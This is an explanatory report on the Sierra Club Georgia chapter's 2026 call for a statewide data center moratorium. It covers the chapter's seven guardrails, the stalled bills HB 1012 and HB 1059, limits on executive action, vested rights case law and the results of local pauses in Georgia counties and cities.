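# The Sierra Club Georgia Chapter's call for a statewide data center moratorium

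## What the Sierra Club Georgia Chapter called for

On October 19, 2026, the Georgia chapter of the Sierra Club, a large US environmental organization, called for a statewide moratorium, or temporary legal halt, on new data center construction. The moratorium would last until Georgia had put in place seven groups of conditions, which the chapter calls guardrails, on transparency, enforceability, electricity costs, clean energy, air pollution, tax breaks, and benefits for local people.

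The Sierra Club (2026) published the demand as a blog post, not a draft law, and left out much of what a law would need. The chapter set no minimum size, so on its face the halt would cover a modest server building as well as a campus that draws as much power as a city. It did not say which public body should impose the halt or what should happen to projects that already have permits. It also set no end date, and the halt would last until all seven groups of guardrails exist.

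### Data centers and the Georgia market

Data centers are large warehouses packed with computer servers, the Sierra Club's Georgia chapter told its members in a September 2025 newsletter. They run cloud storage, online banking and social media, and the growth of artificial intelligence has made them larger and more numerous. In its version of the Sierra Club's *Data Centers*, the Michigan chapter distinguishes the "conventional" facilities that made up most of the industry before 2024 from newer "hyperscale" ones, which need far more electricity and water. A hyperscale facility uses as much energy as a mid-sized city such as Orlando, according to the national Sierra Club's *Data Centers*.

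Georgia had between 200 and 230 data centers in the summer of 2026 and was the country's sixth-largest hub, according to *Warnock Calls for Community Protections from Data Centers*, from Senator Raphael Warnock's office. The number of data centers is a poor measure of power demand, though, because a single new campus can use more power than dozens of older sites. On July 22, 2026, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, announced a $20 billion campus in Effingham County, near Savannah. It would need 3,200 megawatts (MW) of power, about two-thirds of the capacity of Plant Vogtle, Georgia's four-reactor nuclear station.

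In December 2025, the state approved a proposal from Georgia Power, its largest electric utility, to add 10 GW to the grid. The Georgia chapter of the Sierra Club noted the following month that data centers account for 80 percent of that increase. That is 8 GW, or two and a half times the demand of the OpenAI campus. These figures are forecasts and plans, and some of the data centers may never open.

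### Who decides what

Several public bodies in Georgia have different powers over data centers. Cities and counties control zoning, the rules on what an owner may build where, and can use it to allow or block data centers. In August 2026, the Statesboro city council approved a zoning change for a proposed data center despite protests outside city hall, according to the Statesboro Herald's *Southeast Georgia confronts data center wave*. The same month, Van Brimmer (2026) reported in *Coastal Georgia data center lockdown?* that the Savannah council would vote on a temporary ban to give the city time to study its zoning laws.

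Development authorities are local too, but their members are appointed, not elected. They recruit companies and can grant them property tax breaks. The state Department of Community Affairs reviews large projects whose effects reach beyond the host community. Its advisory reviews inform the local government's decision and give the public information about the project, but they cannot stop it.

The Public Service Commission (PSC), an elected state body, sets Georgia Power's rates and approves its power plants. Georgia Power is a regulated monopoly owned by Southern Company, and its customers, the ratepayers, cover its approved costs through their bills. The PSC does not set rates for the state's electric cooperatives and city-owned utilities, so its rate decisions would not cover every utility included in a demand addressed to "utilities" in general. In August 2026 the PSC's staff, without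 a direct vote of the elected commissioners, approved Georgia Power's contract to supply the OpenAI campus. The Sierra Club complained about the lack of a vote on August 27.

The state's Environmental Protection Division issues air permits, including those for data centers' backup diesel generators. The General Assembly, Georgia's legislature, writes tax law and can direct state agencies or limit local powers. The governor can veto its bills, but the legislature can override a veto with a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

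### The seven guardrails

The chapter mostly left open who should act on each demand. The right-hand column below follows from the powers of the bodies just described.

| Guardrail | What the chapter demands | Who could grant it |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | No non-disclosure agreements or secret contracts; data centers disclose energy use, water use and air emissions, and the public can read the reports | Legislature for a statewide rule; local governments and development authorities for their own agreements; PSC for power contracts |
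| Enforceability | All agreements carry penalties that someone can actually impose | Legislature; public bodies that sign the agreements |
| Consumer protections | Data centers pay their full cost of service, with nothing passed to ratepayers at any time; a large load tariff; a separate rate class | PSC for Georgia Power; legislature |
| Maximize clean energy | Clean energy, efficiency and flexible demand cover all growth in data center load; large customers fund additional clean energy; data centers accept some flexibility in their power use | PSC, through its decisions on plants and rates; legislature |
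| Air protection | Clean energy and batteries supply backup power; any diesel generators have Tier 4 controls and run only in emergencies; a study examines the combined effect of existing generators | Environmental Protection Division; legislature |
| End tax breaks for Big Tech | Repeal of the state's sales and use tax exemption for data centers | Legislature, with the governor's signature or an override |
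| Georgians are put first | At least $1 million per MW of capacity for the host community; penalties for missed job promises; Georgian contractors do the building | Local governments and development authorities by contract; legislature for a statewide minimum |

A large load tariff is a set of special rates and contract terms for customers with very high power demand, meant to protect other customers from the costs and risks of serving them. A rate class is a group of customers whose costs the utility counts and charges together. The chapter wants a separate class for large loads so that regulators can compare what these customers cost with what they pay, and spot cost shifting, where one group pays for costs that another caused. Tier 4 is the strictest federal emission standard for new diesel engines of the kind used in generators.

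Every row in the table includes the legislature. Other bodies could grant some of the chapter's requests, but only the General Assembly could grant all of them statewide.

Some of the demands are precise enough to copy into a statute. An inspector can check whether a generator meets Tier 4, and it is easy to verify whether the tax exemption exists. The chapter also set a figure for the community payment, under which OpenAI's 3,200 MW campus would owe at least $3.2 billion, or 16 percent of its announced cost. But the chapter did not specify whether a developer would pay once or every year, or whether new roads and water pipes would count toward the total.

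Other demands lack a clear standard for judging whether they have been met. The chapter wants a "transparent" process for proposing and building a data center. The ban on secret contracts partly clarifies what that means, but the chapter doesn't specify how early the public must learn of a project, or from whom. It wants data centers to have "some level of flexibility" in their power use, but gives no share of load or number of hours. The "full cost of service" depends on how regulators divide the cost of plants and power lines that many customers share. The rule against diesel has an exception for cases where a data center "must" use it, but the chapter gives no criterion for when that is.

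This vagueness matters because the halt would end only once the guardrails on the list are in place. If a guardrail is loosely worded, a developer could argue that it already exists while an opponent keeps arguing that it doesn't. The vagueness would be harmless in an ordinary wish list, since lawmakers would fill in the details.

The seven guardrails don't fully address the chapter's own complaints. The chapter objects to noise, light and sediment in waterways, but none of the guardrails would limit them. The only water provision is a disclosure requirement. The chapter also criticizes the property tax breaks that development authorities grant, but its demand to end tax breaks covers only the sales and use tax exemption.

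### The factual claims behind the demand

The chapter supports its call with a series of factual claims:

- Georgia is one of the top data center markets in the country.
- More than 50 local governments have passed moratoriums over the last several years because of overwhelming local opposition. (Warnock's office counted 24 cities and counties in the summer of 2026.)
- Polling shows that Georgians are deeply concerned about effects on the environment and health.
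- Data centers use massive amounts of energy, add sediment to waterways, and pollute the air with on-site diesel generators. Their noise and light harm people and wildlife. Much about their effect on local water systems is unknown.
- Technology companies and Georgia Power are making record profits while Georgians pay for the costs of data centers.
- The sales and use tax exemption, which the legislature granted in 2018, will cost an estimated $3 billion in fiscal year 2027. The figure comes from Good Jobs First, a group that tracks corporate subsidies.
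- The legislature and the PSC have failed to pass any meaningful regulation of data centers. Twenty data center bills failed in 2026, and in 2024 Governor Brian Kemp vetoed a two-year pause in the tax incentives.
- Unelected development authority officials work with Georgia Power and the Georgia Chamber of Commerce to recruit data centers and give them property tax breaks.
- Utilities use data centers to justify building gas plants and keeping expensive coal plants open.
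- Flexible power use by data centers, particularly at peak times, would lower the needs and costs of the whole system.

### From seeking rules to seeking a halt

Two years earlier, in May 2024, the chapter had asked for much less. It defended HB 1192, a vetoed bill that would have suspended the sales tax exemption for data centers for two years and set up a committee to study the industry's energy demand, while allowing construction to continue. In the Sierra Club's *Response to Gov. Kemp's veto of HB 1192*, chapter director Webber called the veto "beyond disappointing" and described the bill as a positive step in planning for a relatively new industry.

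In September 2025, the chapter sent the Department of Community Affairs an 11-page comment letter urging it to adopt its proposed rules, which would let it resume reviewing some data centers, depending on their size. The department had stopped reviewing data centers that July, saying its existing rules did not list them among the projects it covers. The chapter also asked for nonbinding guidance recommending that data centers use renewable energy and batteries for backup power, or at least for some guidance on the subject and a record of each project's expected emissions.

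The chapter was already willing to support local moratoriums while asking the state only for better rules. Its newsletter that same month reported that members of its Middle Chattahoochee Group, in western Georgia, had helped win moratoriums in the city of LaGrange and in Troup County, with support from the chapter's conservation chair. The members planned to use the time to push for ordinances that would deter new data centers.

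The chapter held that position through the winter. In January 2026, after state auditors had sharply cut their estimate of the industry's economic benefits, it asked lawmakers to pass three bills. HB 528 would have required data centers to disclose more about their electricity and water use and their expected economic impact. SB 34 would have made them pay for the grid upgrades that serve them. HB 559 would have ended the state tax break at the end of 2026, five years early. On March 4, when seven technology companies and President Trump agreed on a pledge to protect households from rising power prices, Webber promised in a Sierra Club statement to keep fighting for "real protections and regulations". That month, the AI Now Institute's *North Star Data Center Policy Toolkit* (2026), a collection of state and local policy proposals, thanked Hannah Baker, a member of the chapter's staff, among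 others.

The chapter says it took a harder line in October because the state had failed to act, and its main evidence is the 20 lost bills. Events on the coast probably contributed, although the October post does not mention them. In August, the Sierra Club and two other environmental groups formally objected to the OpenAI power contract and lost. The day after the club complained about the approval, US Senator Warnock of Georgia called for a moratorium in the state, citing the lack of transparency around the Effingham County project (Nelson, 2026, *Warnock calls for data center moratorium in Georgia*). The Southern Alliance for Clean Energy, which joined the objection, has made a narrower proposal than the chapter's. In *4 Reasons the Southeast Should Pause the Data Center Gold Rush*, Smith asks for 18 months without new large data centers in Georgia and four nearby states.

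Most of the chapter's proposals stayed the same. The three January bills correspond to the guardrails on transparency, consumer costs and tax breaks, and its 2025 battery recommendation now appears under air protection. The payment per megawatt and the requirement to hire Georgian contractors do not appear in those earlier statements. The larger change is that a moratorium would make developers wait, whereas the January approach allowed them to keep building while lawmakers argued. Having to wait would give developers a reason to want the guardrails passed.

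### Other chapters and the national organization

Michigan's chapter had gone through the same change eight months earlier. In 2024 it wanted the state to establish clear safeguards to manage the industry's growth (Sierra Club, 2024). In February 2026 it called for a temporary moratorium on all data center development. State regulators had prompted the call by approving a 1.4 GW project in Saline Township *ex parte*, a shortened procedure that bypassed important steps of public scrutiny. Michigan's proposed moratorium has looser conditions for ending than Georgia's. It would end once legislators agreed to a comprehensive state plan to keep the projects from harming communities and the environment, which leaves room for compromise. Georgia's chapter wrote its terms down in advance, so its supporters can hold it to them, but it has less room to accept a partial deal.

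Other Sierra Club chapters have made similar demands. In its petition *Enough is Enough*, the Virginia chapter asks for a pause until lawmakers adopt safeguards. In September 2026 the Kansas chapter joined a coalition's call for a moratorium, published in the Sierra Club's *WEALTH Coalition Demands Data Center Moratorium Pending Adoption of Guardrails* (2026). The Kansas list includes protection of local water resources and buffer zones around schools, hospitals and neighborhoods, neither of which is on Georgia's list. A California chapter wants a moratorium in a single city, according to the Sierra Club's *San Jose Considering Wave of AI Data Center Developments* (2026).

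The national organization has not joined them in calling for a moratorium. Its data center campaign asks for customer protection, transparency and clean energy, and for communities to stop individual bad projects "when all else fails". In June 2026, Food & Water Watch (2026), an environmental campaign group, sent Congress a letter demanding a national moratorium. Seven Georgia organizations signed it, but neither the national Sierra Club nor any of its chapters did. Transcend's *Climate Activists Take on a New Foe* counted more than 500 signatories and noted the club's absence. In November, *The Data Center Buildout Will Soon Face Congressional Opposition*, in the club's own Sierra Magazine, covered the campaign for a federal moratorium bill, but a national report released the same month again called for guardrails.

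There may be no formal national policy on data centers yet. In August 2026, the Sierra Club's national policy list, *Climate and Energy Policies*, had an entry for cryptocurrency mining but none for data centers. In January, a Pennsylvania chapter member had described a national data center policy as "pending" (Wylie 2026, *SC/PA Data Center Collaboration*), but this was a mailing list remark and is weak evidence.

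In May 2026 the New Jersey Sierra Club (2026) declared that "The Sierra Club does not support a data center moratorium". Despite that wording, it was not speaking for the whole club, since Michigan's chapter had been campaigning for a moratorium since February. The New Jersey chapter treats data centers as a national issue and wants to avoid pushing them into marginalized communities or into states with weak environmental regulation. If a halt in one state mainly moves construction to another, it protects the first state's residents at the expense of the second's, and may do nothing for the climate. The Georgia chapter does not answer this objection in its post.

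## How Georgia could impose a statewide pause

Georgia could halt data center construction by passing a law. A governor acting alone could probably impose a narrower pause through the state agencies that answer to the governor. Lawmakers introduced two moratorium bills in 2026, and both stalled in the House, but they are still the best guide to how a Georgia moratorium might work.

### The two bills of 2026

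State Representative Ruwa Romman, a Democrat then running for governor, introduced House Bill 1012 in January 2026. Romman told The Atlanta Voice (2026) that a pause would give state and local officials time to write rules and would let Georgians vote in that year's Public Service Commission elections first. Officials would also study water use, energy use and actual revenue "instead of just projections", according to Axios' *Georgia emerges as a battleground over AI data centers*.

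The Georgia General Assembly's *House Bill 1012* (2026) would have barred counties, cities, local authorities and other political subdivisions from issuing any permit, license or certificate allowing the construction or development of a data center until March 1, 2027. The ban covered approvals under the parts of Georgia's code on local government, buildings, natural resources and fire safety. It did not cover state agencies, so the Environmental Protection Division could have kept issuing air permits. This would have mattered little in practice, because a developer cannot build without a building permit.

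Georgia's constitution gives counties and cities the power of zoning and expressly lets the legislature set procedures for using it. A county could therefore argue that a statewide ban takes over a decision that belongs to the county. The sponsors relied on a different clause, Article III, Section VI, Paragraph II(a)(1), which lets the General Assembly restrict land use to protect the state's natural resources, environment and "vital areas", and they repeated that language in the bill's opening findings. A pause to protect water, air and land fits the clause well. Electricity bills and lost tax revenue, two of the chapter's main complaints, fit it much less easily, so sponsors of a new bill would do well to emphasize the environment.

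HB 1012 defined a data center as a facility, campus or set of connected facilities that houses working servers and exists to cool, secure and connect data. Like the chapter, the sponsors set no minimum size, so the pause might have delayed a hospital or university that wanted a new server building as well as OpenAI. Maine's legislature avoided this problem by applying its freeze only to data centers using more than 20 MW, as McGuireWoods' *Maine's Near-Miss on Data Center Moratorium Is Wake-Up Call to Industry* explains, but the governor vetoed the bill.

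The ban in HB 1012 would have begun as soon as the bill became law, but it exempted any permit issued before July 1, 2026. Developers could have rushed permits through until the end of June, so in practice the pause would have lasted eight months. Lawmakers would have had about seven weeks in the 2027 legislative session, which starts in January, to pass new rules before the pause expired and permits resumed.

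Representative Derrick Jackson, another Democrat, proposed a longer pause. The Georgia General Assembly's *House Bill 1059* (2026) used the same definition and exemption, but its ban would have run from July 1, 2026, to December 31, 2028. It would also have created a 14-member commission to study how data centers affect the grid, water, health and housing. Legislative leaders would have appointed six members and the governor three, all three from the power industry. The PSC's chair would have filled two seats, and the heads of three state agencies would have held the rest. Nobody would have held a seat on behalf of residents, local governments or environmental groups.

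The commission was to conduct a three-year study and report its findings, including a recommended zoning ordinance, by October 1, 2029, nine months after the ban would have expired. Local governments could therefore have resumed issuing permits before seeing the findings.

Both bills might also have failed to stop rezonings. They barred permits, licenses and certificates, and a rezoning is arguably none of these because it is a vote to change the local rules. City councils and county commissions might have kept rezoning land for data centers throughout the pause, leaving developers ready to apply for building permits on the day it ended.

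Neither bill passed. The last action on HB 1012 was its second reading in the House on January 28, according to BillTrack50's *GA HB1012* (2026). HB 1059 reached the same stage on February 2, according to BillTrack50's *GA HB1059* (2026). Both had failed by April 2, and were among the roughly 20 failed data center measures counted in Axios' *Data center fight hits Georgia politics* (2026).

Supporters would need a new bill in 2027. An unfinished bill in Georgia's legislature can carry over from the first year of a two-year term to the second, but not into the next term, and both of these bills belonged to the 2025–2026 term. A new bill needs a sponsor, committee approval, a majority in each chamber, and either the governor's signature or enough votes to override a veto. It also needs new dates, since HB 1012's pause would end on March 1.

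### What a governor could do alone

Governor-elect Keisha Lance Bottoms promised a construction moratorium during the 2026 campaign. Bluestein, Mitchell and colleagues (2026) report in *Data center crackdown emerges as Keisha Lance Bottoms' first big test* that, after the election, lawyers at Eversheds Sutherland questioned whether a governor could impose one statewide through executive action alone. The lawyers thought a temporary or more targeted pause was possible, particularly if the new administration and the General Assembly could agree on protecting resources or ratepayers.

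They doubt that a governor could order a pause because the state constitution gives legislative power to the General Assembly, as Ballotpedia's *Article III, Georgia Constitution* shows, and local governments do most of the zoning and permitting. A governor can tell state agencies how to use the powers they already have. But county building inspectors do not work for the governor, and ordering them to refuse lawful applications would amount to making a new land use law.

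The governor cannot direct the PSC either, because voters elect its members separately. Even a willing PSC could not order a halt, because it "does not approve data center construction, location or operation", according to its spring newsletter (Georgia Public Service Commission, 2026). This limits what a newly elected commissioner who supports a moratorium can do (WSB-TV, *Newly elected PSC member supports data center moratorium*, 2026). The PSC could slow projects indirectly by rejecting the power plants or contracts that Georgia Power wants for them. Experts told Law360 that legal constraints and the slow pace of energy planning may limit any near-term effect (*Ga. Utility Board Likely To Tighten Rules For Data Centers*). Georgia also lets large new customers choose their electricity supplier, so a developer that Georgia Power turned away could try an electric cooperative.

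Some opponents of data centers want the governor to use emergency powers. In an opinion piece for the Atlanta Journal-Constitution, *Georgia faces a public health disaster*, Roberson (2026) called for a data center state of emergency and pointed to that year's severe drought. Georgia's emergency law gives a governor wide authority, but a declaration lapses after 30 days unless the governor renews it, and the legislature can end it at any time. The governor would also have to persuade a court that years of steady construction count as an emergency. The drought is closer to an emergency, but it would more naturally justify limits on water use than a ban on building.

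A pause on state environmental permits looks more promising. In July 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul of New York paused discretionary environmental permits for new data centers for one year, as WilmerHale's *Using Temporary Pauses to Develop Permanent Regulation* describes. In Georgia, the obvious permits to pause would be the air permits for backup diesel generators, because few developers would finance a large campus without backup power. The Environmental Protection Division issues these permits, and the governor appoints the board of its parent department.

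An agency can more easily delay a decision on a discretionary permit, one the law lets it weigh whether to grant at all. But if Georgia law entitles an applicant to an air permit once it meets every emission standard, a developer could ask a court to make the agency issue one. The federal Clean Air Act also requires agencies to decide on construction permits for the largest sources of pollution within a year of receiving a complete application. The governor would have a stronger legal position asking the agency to tighten its generator rules through the normal process, but that takes longer and would not stop developers in the meantime.

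An air permit pause would also not stop developers who already had their permits or those who used batteries for backup. The chapter might not mind the second group, because it wants data centers to use batteries. But a battery-backed campus could still have a secret power contract and a full sales tax exemption, and the pause would address neither.

### Projects that a pause could not stop

Any pause would be limited by vested rights, which protect developers from a rule change once they have a permit or have made a substantial investment. The legislature could not simply override these rights with a new law. In *Spalding County v. East Enterprises*, a dispute over land zoned for mobile homes, the Georgia Supreme Court relied on an earlier ruling that the state and US constitutions both protect them.

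In the leading case, *WMM Properties v. Cobb County* (1986), the Georgia Supreme Court described four types of vested right. The strongest comes with a building permit. According to the legal guide *Vested Rights, Grandfathering, And Moratoria*, once a county has issued a permit, the owner may build under it despite a later zoning change, even without having spent much money. The other types protect owners who filed a proper application under the old rules, who are following an approved development plan, or who spent substantial sums because officials assured them that they would probably get a permit.

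HB 1012 accounted for only the first type. A developer whose complete application was still pending on July 1, 2026, would have fallen under the ban, but could have sued for the permit and might well have won. A 2027 bill could avoid those lawsuits by exempting applications already on file, but that would give developers a reason to file as many as possible before the bill passed.

Rights based on officials' assurances are harder to prove. In *Cannon v. Clayton County*, a Georgia Supreme Court case, the owners qualified because they had received assurances and had spent money beyond the purchase price in reliance on the zoning. In *Meeks v. City of Buford*, the owners relied on a zoning variance more than 15 years old but had not spent a significant amount because of it.

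*Carson v. Brown*, a long dispute in Forsyth County, depended on what counts as an assurance from zoning officials. The Georgia Court of Appeals sided with the landowner in 2021 because he had bought the property and spent money in reliance on its zoning and on zoning officials' assurance, according to the court's later opinion, *Carson v. Brown* (2023). The Georgia Supreme Court held that the lower court had been wrong to find such an assurance in a discussion on March 14, 2016. A data center developer who had only talked privately with county staff would therefore be in a weak position. Encouragement from a development authority might not help either, since the rule concerns zoning officials' assurances.

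Courts also have to decide how far a vested right extends. In *Banks County v. Chambers of Georgia, Inc*, the trial court applied one to all 487 acres in an application, and its scope became an issue on appeal. Scope matters for data centers because developers often build a campus in stages over many years. One company may also prepare a site and sell it to another. In *BBC Land & Development, Inc. v. Butts County* (2007), the Georgia Supreme Court considered whether a buyer acquires the seller's vested rights. In a Georgia opinion reproduced by FindLaw, the court explained that these rights exist because their owner spent money, took on obligations or otherwise changed position. That reasoning makes it harder for a buyer to rely on what the seller spent.

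A permit that a local government issued in violation of its own ordinance is void, and the holder gains no vested right even after spending heavily, according to *Vested Rights And Nonconforming Uses*. During a moratorium, opponents of a project would therefore have good reason to look for mistakes in the permits that it left in force.

Landowners without a vested right could still bring a takings claim, arguing that the state owes them compensation because the pause deprived them of their property. The main federal precedent, *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002), favors the state. The US Supreme Court held that a 32-month building moratorium around Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking. Courts look at how much the owner lost, what the owner could reasonably expect, and what kind of action the government took. A data center moratorium would leave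 owners free to build warehouses or homes, so most claims would probably fail. But the justices also suggested that moratoriums lasting more than a year might deserve special skepticism. That concern would have applied to HB 1059's 30-month pause but not to HB 1012's eight-month one. A halt with no end date would be the most vulnerable to a takings claim, because the state could not say how long it would last.

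Federal law is a smaller obstacle for now. Thompson Hine's *Freeze, Study, Regulate, Repeat* notes that the federal government has tried to speed up permits for AI infrastructure while Georgia's local governments add restrictions. However, a faster federal permit does not replace a county building permit. Congress could pass a law overriding state moratoriums, but the bills that McGuireWoods (2026) lists from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez would stop construction nationwide.

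### A half-permitted campus

The table uses a hypothetical plan for a 1,000 MW campus with four equal buildings to show how HB 1012 differs from the chapter's demand. The county has rezoned the whole site, and the developer has paid for roads and a substation to serve all of it. The table assumes each pause took effect on July 1, 2026.

| Building | Position on June 30, 2026 | Under HB 1012 | Under the chapter's wording |
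|---|---|---|---|
| A | Under construction | Work continues | Work probably continues |
| B | Permit issued, no work begun | Work can start | Unclear, but the permit would give the developer a strong case in court |
| C | Complete permit application filed | Waits until March 1, 2027, unless a court orders the permit | Probably waits for all seven guardrails, unless a court orders the permit |
| D | Drawings only | Waits until March 1, 2027 | Waits for all seven guardrails, unless the whole campus counts as an existing project |

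HB 1012 exempted individual permits rather than whole projects, so the permits for A and B would not have covered C and D. The developer could have argued that the roads and substation created a vested right to finish the campus, but might have spent most of the eight months in court. Even A could have been held up, because a finished building normally needs a certificate of occupancy before anyone can use it, and HB 1012 barred new "certificates" that would allow a data center's "development". Lawmakers probably did not mean to leave finished buildings empty, and one more sentence in the bill could have made that clear.

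The chapter's call for a moratorium on "new data center construction" is harder to apply because "new" could describe either the data center or the construction. If it describes the data center, the developer could say that the campus already exists and finish all four buildings. If it describes the construction, C and D must stop, and the chapter might want B to stop as well. The choice of reading affects between 500 and 750 MW.

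At $1 million per megawatt, the host community would receive $1 billion if the payment covered the whole campus, or $500 million if it covered only buildings without permits when the moratorium began.

### When the pause would end

The chapter does not say who would decide when the guardrails were in place. The legislature could decide that itself and end the moratorium with another vote, or it could give the decision to an agency or to a commission like the one in HB 1059. If the law named nobody, a judge would probably have to decide.

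Some guardrails could be difficult to certify. The chapter wants a guarantee that data center costs will not reach ratepayers "at any point in time". The PSC can adopt a rule with that aim, but nobody can confirm in 2027 that it will still work in 2045, when customers may be paying for plants built today. The moratorium could end when the PSC adopts the rule, or it could continue until there is evidence that the rule works, which could take decades.

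The larger problem is that every guardrail has to pass. If each of the seven groups had an independent 80 percent chance of adoption within two years, the chance of all seven passing in that time would be only about 21 percent. The real chances are not independent, since one majority in the legislature could adopt several guardrails in a single bill. But parts of the list would probably need work from the PSC, the Environmental Protection Division and local governments, and a delay at any of them would keep the pause in place statewide.

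People who want no data centers at all could prolong the moratorium by blocking whichever guardrail was easiest to stop, even one they liked. Developers could do little about it on their own, because even a company that used only clean energy, paid its full costs and gave the host community its money would still have to wait for the tax exemption to end.

The legislature could repeal the moratorium at any time, but construction would stay stopped until lawmakers acted. That leverage over developers would also make the plan hard to pass. Except for any who lost or gave up their seats, the legislators who let the 2026 bills die would be among those voting on it. A majority willing to pass the moratorium could probably pass many of the guardrails directly.

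A fixed end date would make a moratorium easier to defend in court and easier for cautious legislators to support, and builders and lenders could plan around it. But it would reduce leverage over the industry, which could wait for the moratorium to expire if it disliked the proposed rules. Eight months is a short delay for a campus that takes years to build, and under HB 1012 permits would have resumed on March 1, 2027, even if the legislature had passed nothing. The Southern Alliance for Clean Energy's *4 Reasons SACE Calls for 18-Month Moratorium* (2026) proposes a pause long enough for a full legislative session, but the industry could still wait for it to end.

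Under Senator Raphael Warnock's version, the state would lift the moratorium for individual projects that had safeguards on utility bills, transparency and pollution, according to his office's *Warnock Visits Future OpenAI Data Center Site, Calls for Statewide Moratorium*. A developer that met those conditions could proceed without waiting for every institution in Georgia to act. The state would still need someone to judge each project, and there would be less pressure for general rules, since the companies best able to lobby for them could get their own campuses approved first.

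## What data center pauses have done in Georgia and elsewhere

Dozens of Georgia cities and counties have already adopted data center moratoriums like the one the chapter wants statewide. Most are about a year old or younger, so there is better evidence of how governments use the time than of how the pauses affect investment. The results are clearer in Singapore, Dublin and Amsterdam, which acted years earlier.

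### How many Georgia governments have paused

The chapter's count of more than 50 local moratoriums is plausible but higher than the independent counts. Georgia Tech's Energy Policy and Innovation Center had found almost 40 by August 2026, according to Route Fifty's *Many localities have tried data center moratoriums, tracker finds* (2026). The law firm Thompson Hine listed at least 12, using information from June.

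The law firm's list is short mainly because it includes only counties, 12 in all, and leaves out cities such as Roswell, Griffin and LaGrange. It also omits Rockdale County, which extended a pause on data centers and battery storage, according to FOX 5 Atlanta's *New data center applications paused in Rockdale County*.

*Georgia Moratoria* (2026), an online inventory, listed 24 pauses by late April, ten of which had already ended or been replaced by something else. Thompson Hine's list adds five counties. Rockdale and Walker County (2026), which announced its pause in June, bring the total to 31. The Albany Herald's *Following Lee's lead, Terrell County hits pause on data centers* adds Lee and Terrell counties, and 95.5 WSB's *As Georgia communities restrict data centers, one city considers lifting its ban* (2026) adds Cherokee County and the city of Marietta. With Savannah, that makes 36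 named places, and there are surely others, since a small county's vote may go unreported.

Georgia Tech's count would have needed about a dozen more pauses between August and mid-October to pass 50. The Statesboro Herald reported that moratoriums spread across southeast Georgia after OpenAI announced its campus, so the count could have risen that much. GatherGov (2026), a company that tracks public meetings, listed 45 Georgia jurisdictions "in a formal process" by early September, more than in any other state. That category may include proposals that never passed.

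National counts vary even more. The National League of Cities found 76 local governments that had at least attempted a moratorium or ban, while GatherGov counted 270 that had adopted a moratorium in roughly the first eight months of 2026. The league listed three permanent bans nationwide and missed the one in Fayetteville, Georgia. A gap between two trackers is therefore weak evidence that either is wrong.

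The chapter is less accurate about timing and motive. It says the moratoriums came "over the last several years", but the public broadcaster GPB (2025) counted only eight between March and October 2025, so most came in the year before the chapter's call. It also attributes them to overwhelming local opposition. That was true in some places, but Thomas County had no data center plans to consider when it voted, and commissioners in Decatur County said no developer had approached them recently. They wanted rules in place first. Hall County's pause also covered detention centers and dense housing, and followed federal activity on a detention facility.

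### From a pause to permanent rules

By the end of April 2026, four of the ten finished pauses in the inventory had led to permanent rules. Another four had expired with no replacement on record. Newton County had replaced its first pause with a longer one, and Jones County had to start again because it had not given proper legal notice of its zoning changes.

The table follows eight places through to early December 2026.

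| Place | Pause began | How long it lasted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fayetteville | January 2026 | About 5 weeks | Ban on new data centers in every zoning district |
| Athens-Clarke County | December 2025 | 4 months | Heavy industrial zones only, with tighter review and cooling systems that reuse their water |
| Social Circle | September 2025 | Up to 6 months | A special permit for each project, even in industrial zones, plus noise and screening standards |
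| Coweta County | May 2025 | 6 months | Permanent ordinance, then approval of a large campus |
| DeKalb County | June 2025 | At least 15 months | Commissioners rejected the draft rules |
| Cobb County | February 2026 | Extended into 2027 | Review continues |
| Bulloch County | February 2026 | Extended into 2027 | Commissioners have moved toward an outright ban |
| Marietta | July 2026 | Extended through 2027 | Council considered permanent limits, then prolonged the pause |

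Coweta County, southwest of Atlanta, is the best example of a pause that delayed a project without stopping it. The county paused data center applications in May 2025, after residents petitioned against two proposals. The pause expired on November 3, six weeks before commissioners adopted the permanent ordinance, so a developer might have applied in between. In April 2026 the commissioners voted 3–2 to rezone 829 acres, with 17 conditions, for one of the two proposals, a campus of about 900 MW called Project Sail. The pause gave the county time to write standards before the vote, but nobody can say how many of the conditions it would have obtained without the pause.

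Staff in DeKalb County, in metro Atlanta, spent about a year on data center rules that the county commission then rejected. The rules would have confined data centers to industrial areas and required most projects to get a special land use permit, which the commission decides case by case. The June 2026 draft capped a campus at 1 million square feet of disturbed land and widened the buffer around homes from 500 to 750 feet. On June 23 the commissioners voted 5–2 to postpone a decision, then reconsidered and rejected the rules unanimously, according to WABE's *DeKalb Commission denies data center regulations* (2026). Thompson Hine described the tiered rules as adopted, but the county's *Data Center Text Amendment* page confirms the rejection. A week before the vote, the commission had extended its data center pause through September 30, and in November 95.5 WSB still listed DeKalb among the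 counties with pauses.

Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* (2026) argues that a moratorium works only if governments also gather data, make information public and get legislators, companies and residents to work together. DeKalb County did much of that and still could not agree on rules. Lack of information is also becoming a weaker excuse for a long pause. According to *EPIcenter Launches Georgia Data Center Ordinance Hub*, Georgia Tech researchers reviewed the codes of about 180 Georgia cities and counties and sorted the data center provisions they found into 19 topics. A county can quickly copy a provision such as a neighbor's noise limit, but its commissioners still have to approve it.

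Governments can also write rules without first imposing a moratorium. Hunter (2026) counted 20 counties and 15 cities that had added data center language to their development codes since 2024, and 18 more that were drafting it. By comparison, only a handful of moratoriums are known to have ended in permanent rules.

Thompson Hine expected most of Georgia's active moratoriums to expire in late 2026, but several governments have since extended theirs. Cobb County added 180 days in August (WSB-TV, *Cobb County commission extends data center moratorium 180 days*, 2026). Marietta's mayor, Steve Tumlin, supported replacing the city's pause with a rule that would limit data centers to heavily industrial areas and require a special permit. The council instead extended the pause through the end of 2027 (WSB-TV, *Metro Atlanta city extends data center moratorium through end of 2027*, 2026). Marietta's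 utility cannot serve a project larger than 20 MW, so the pause mostly blocks campuses that the city could not power.

A fixed end date reassures builders only if they believe it, and these extensions by Georgia's local governments give them reason to doubt it. Extending a pause is the easier vote for a divided board because it offends neither residents who want a ban nor members who want rules.

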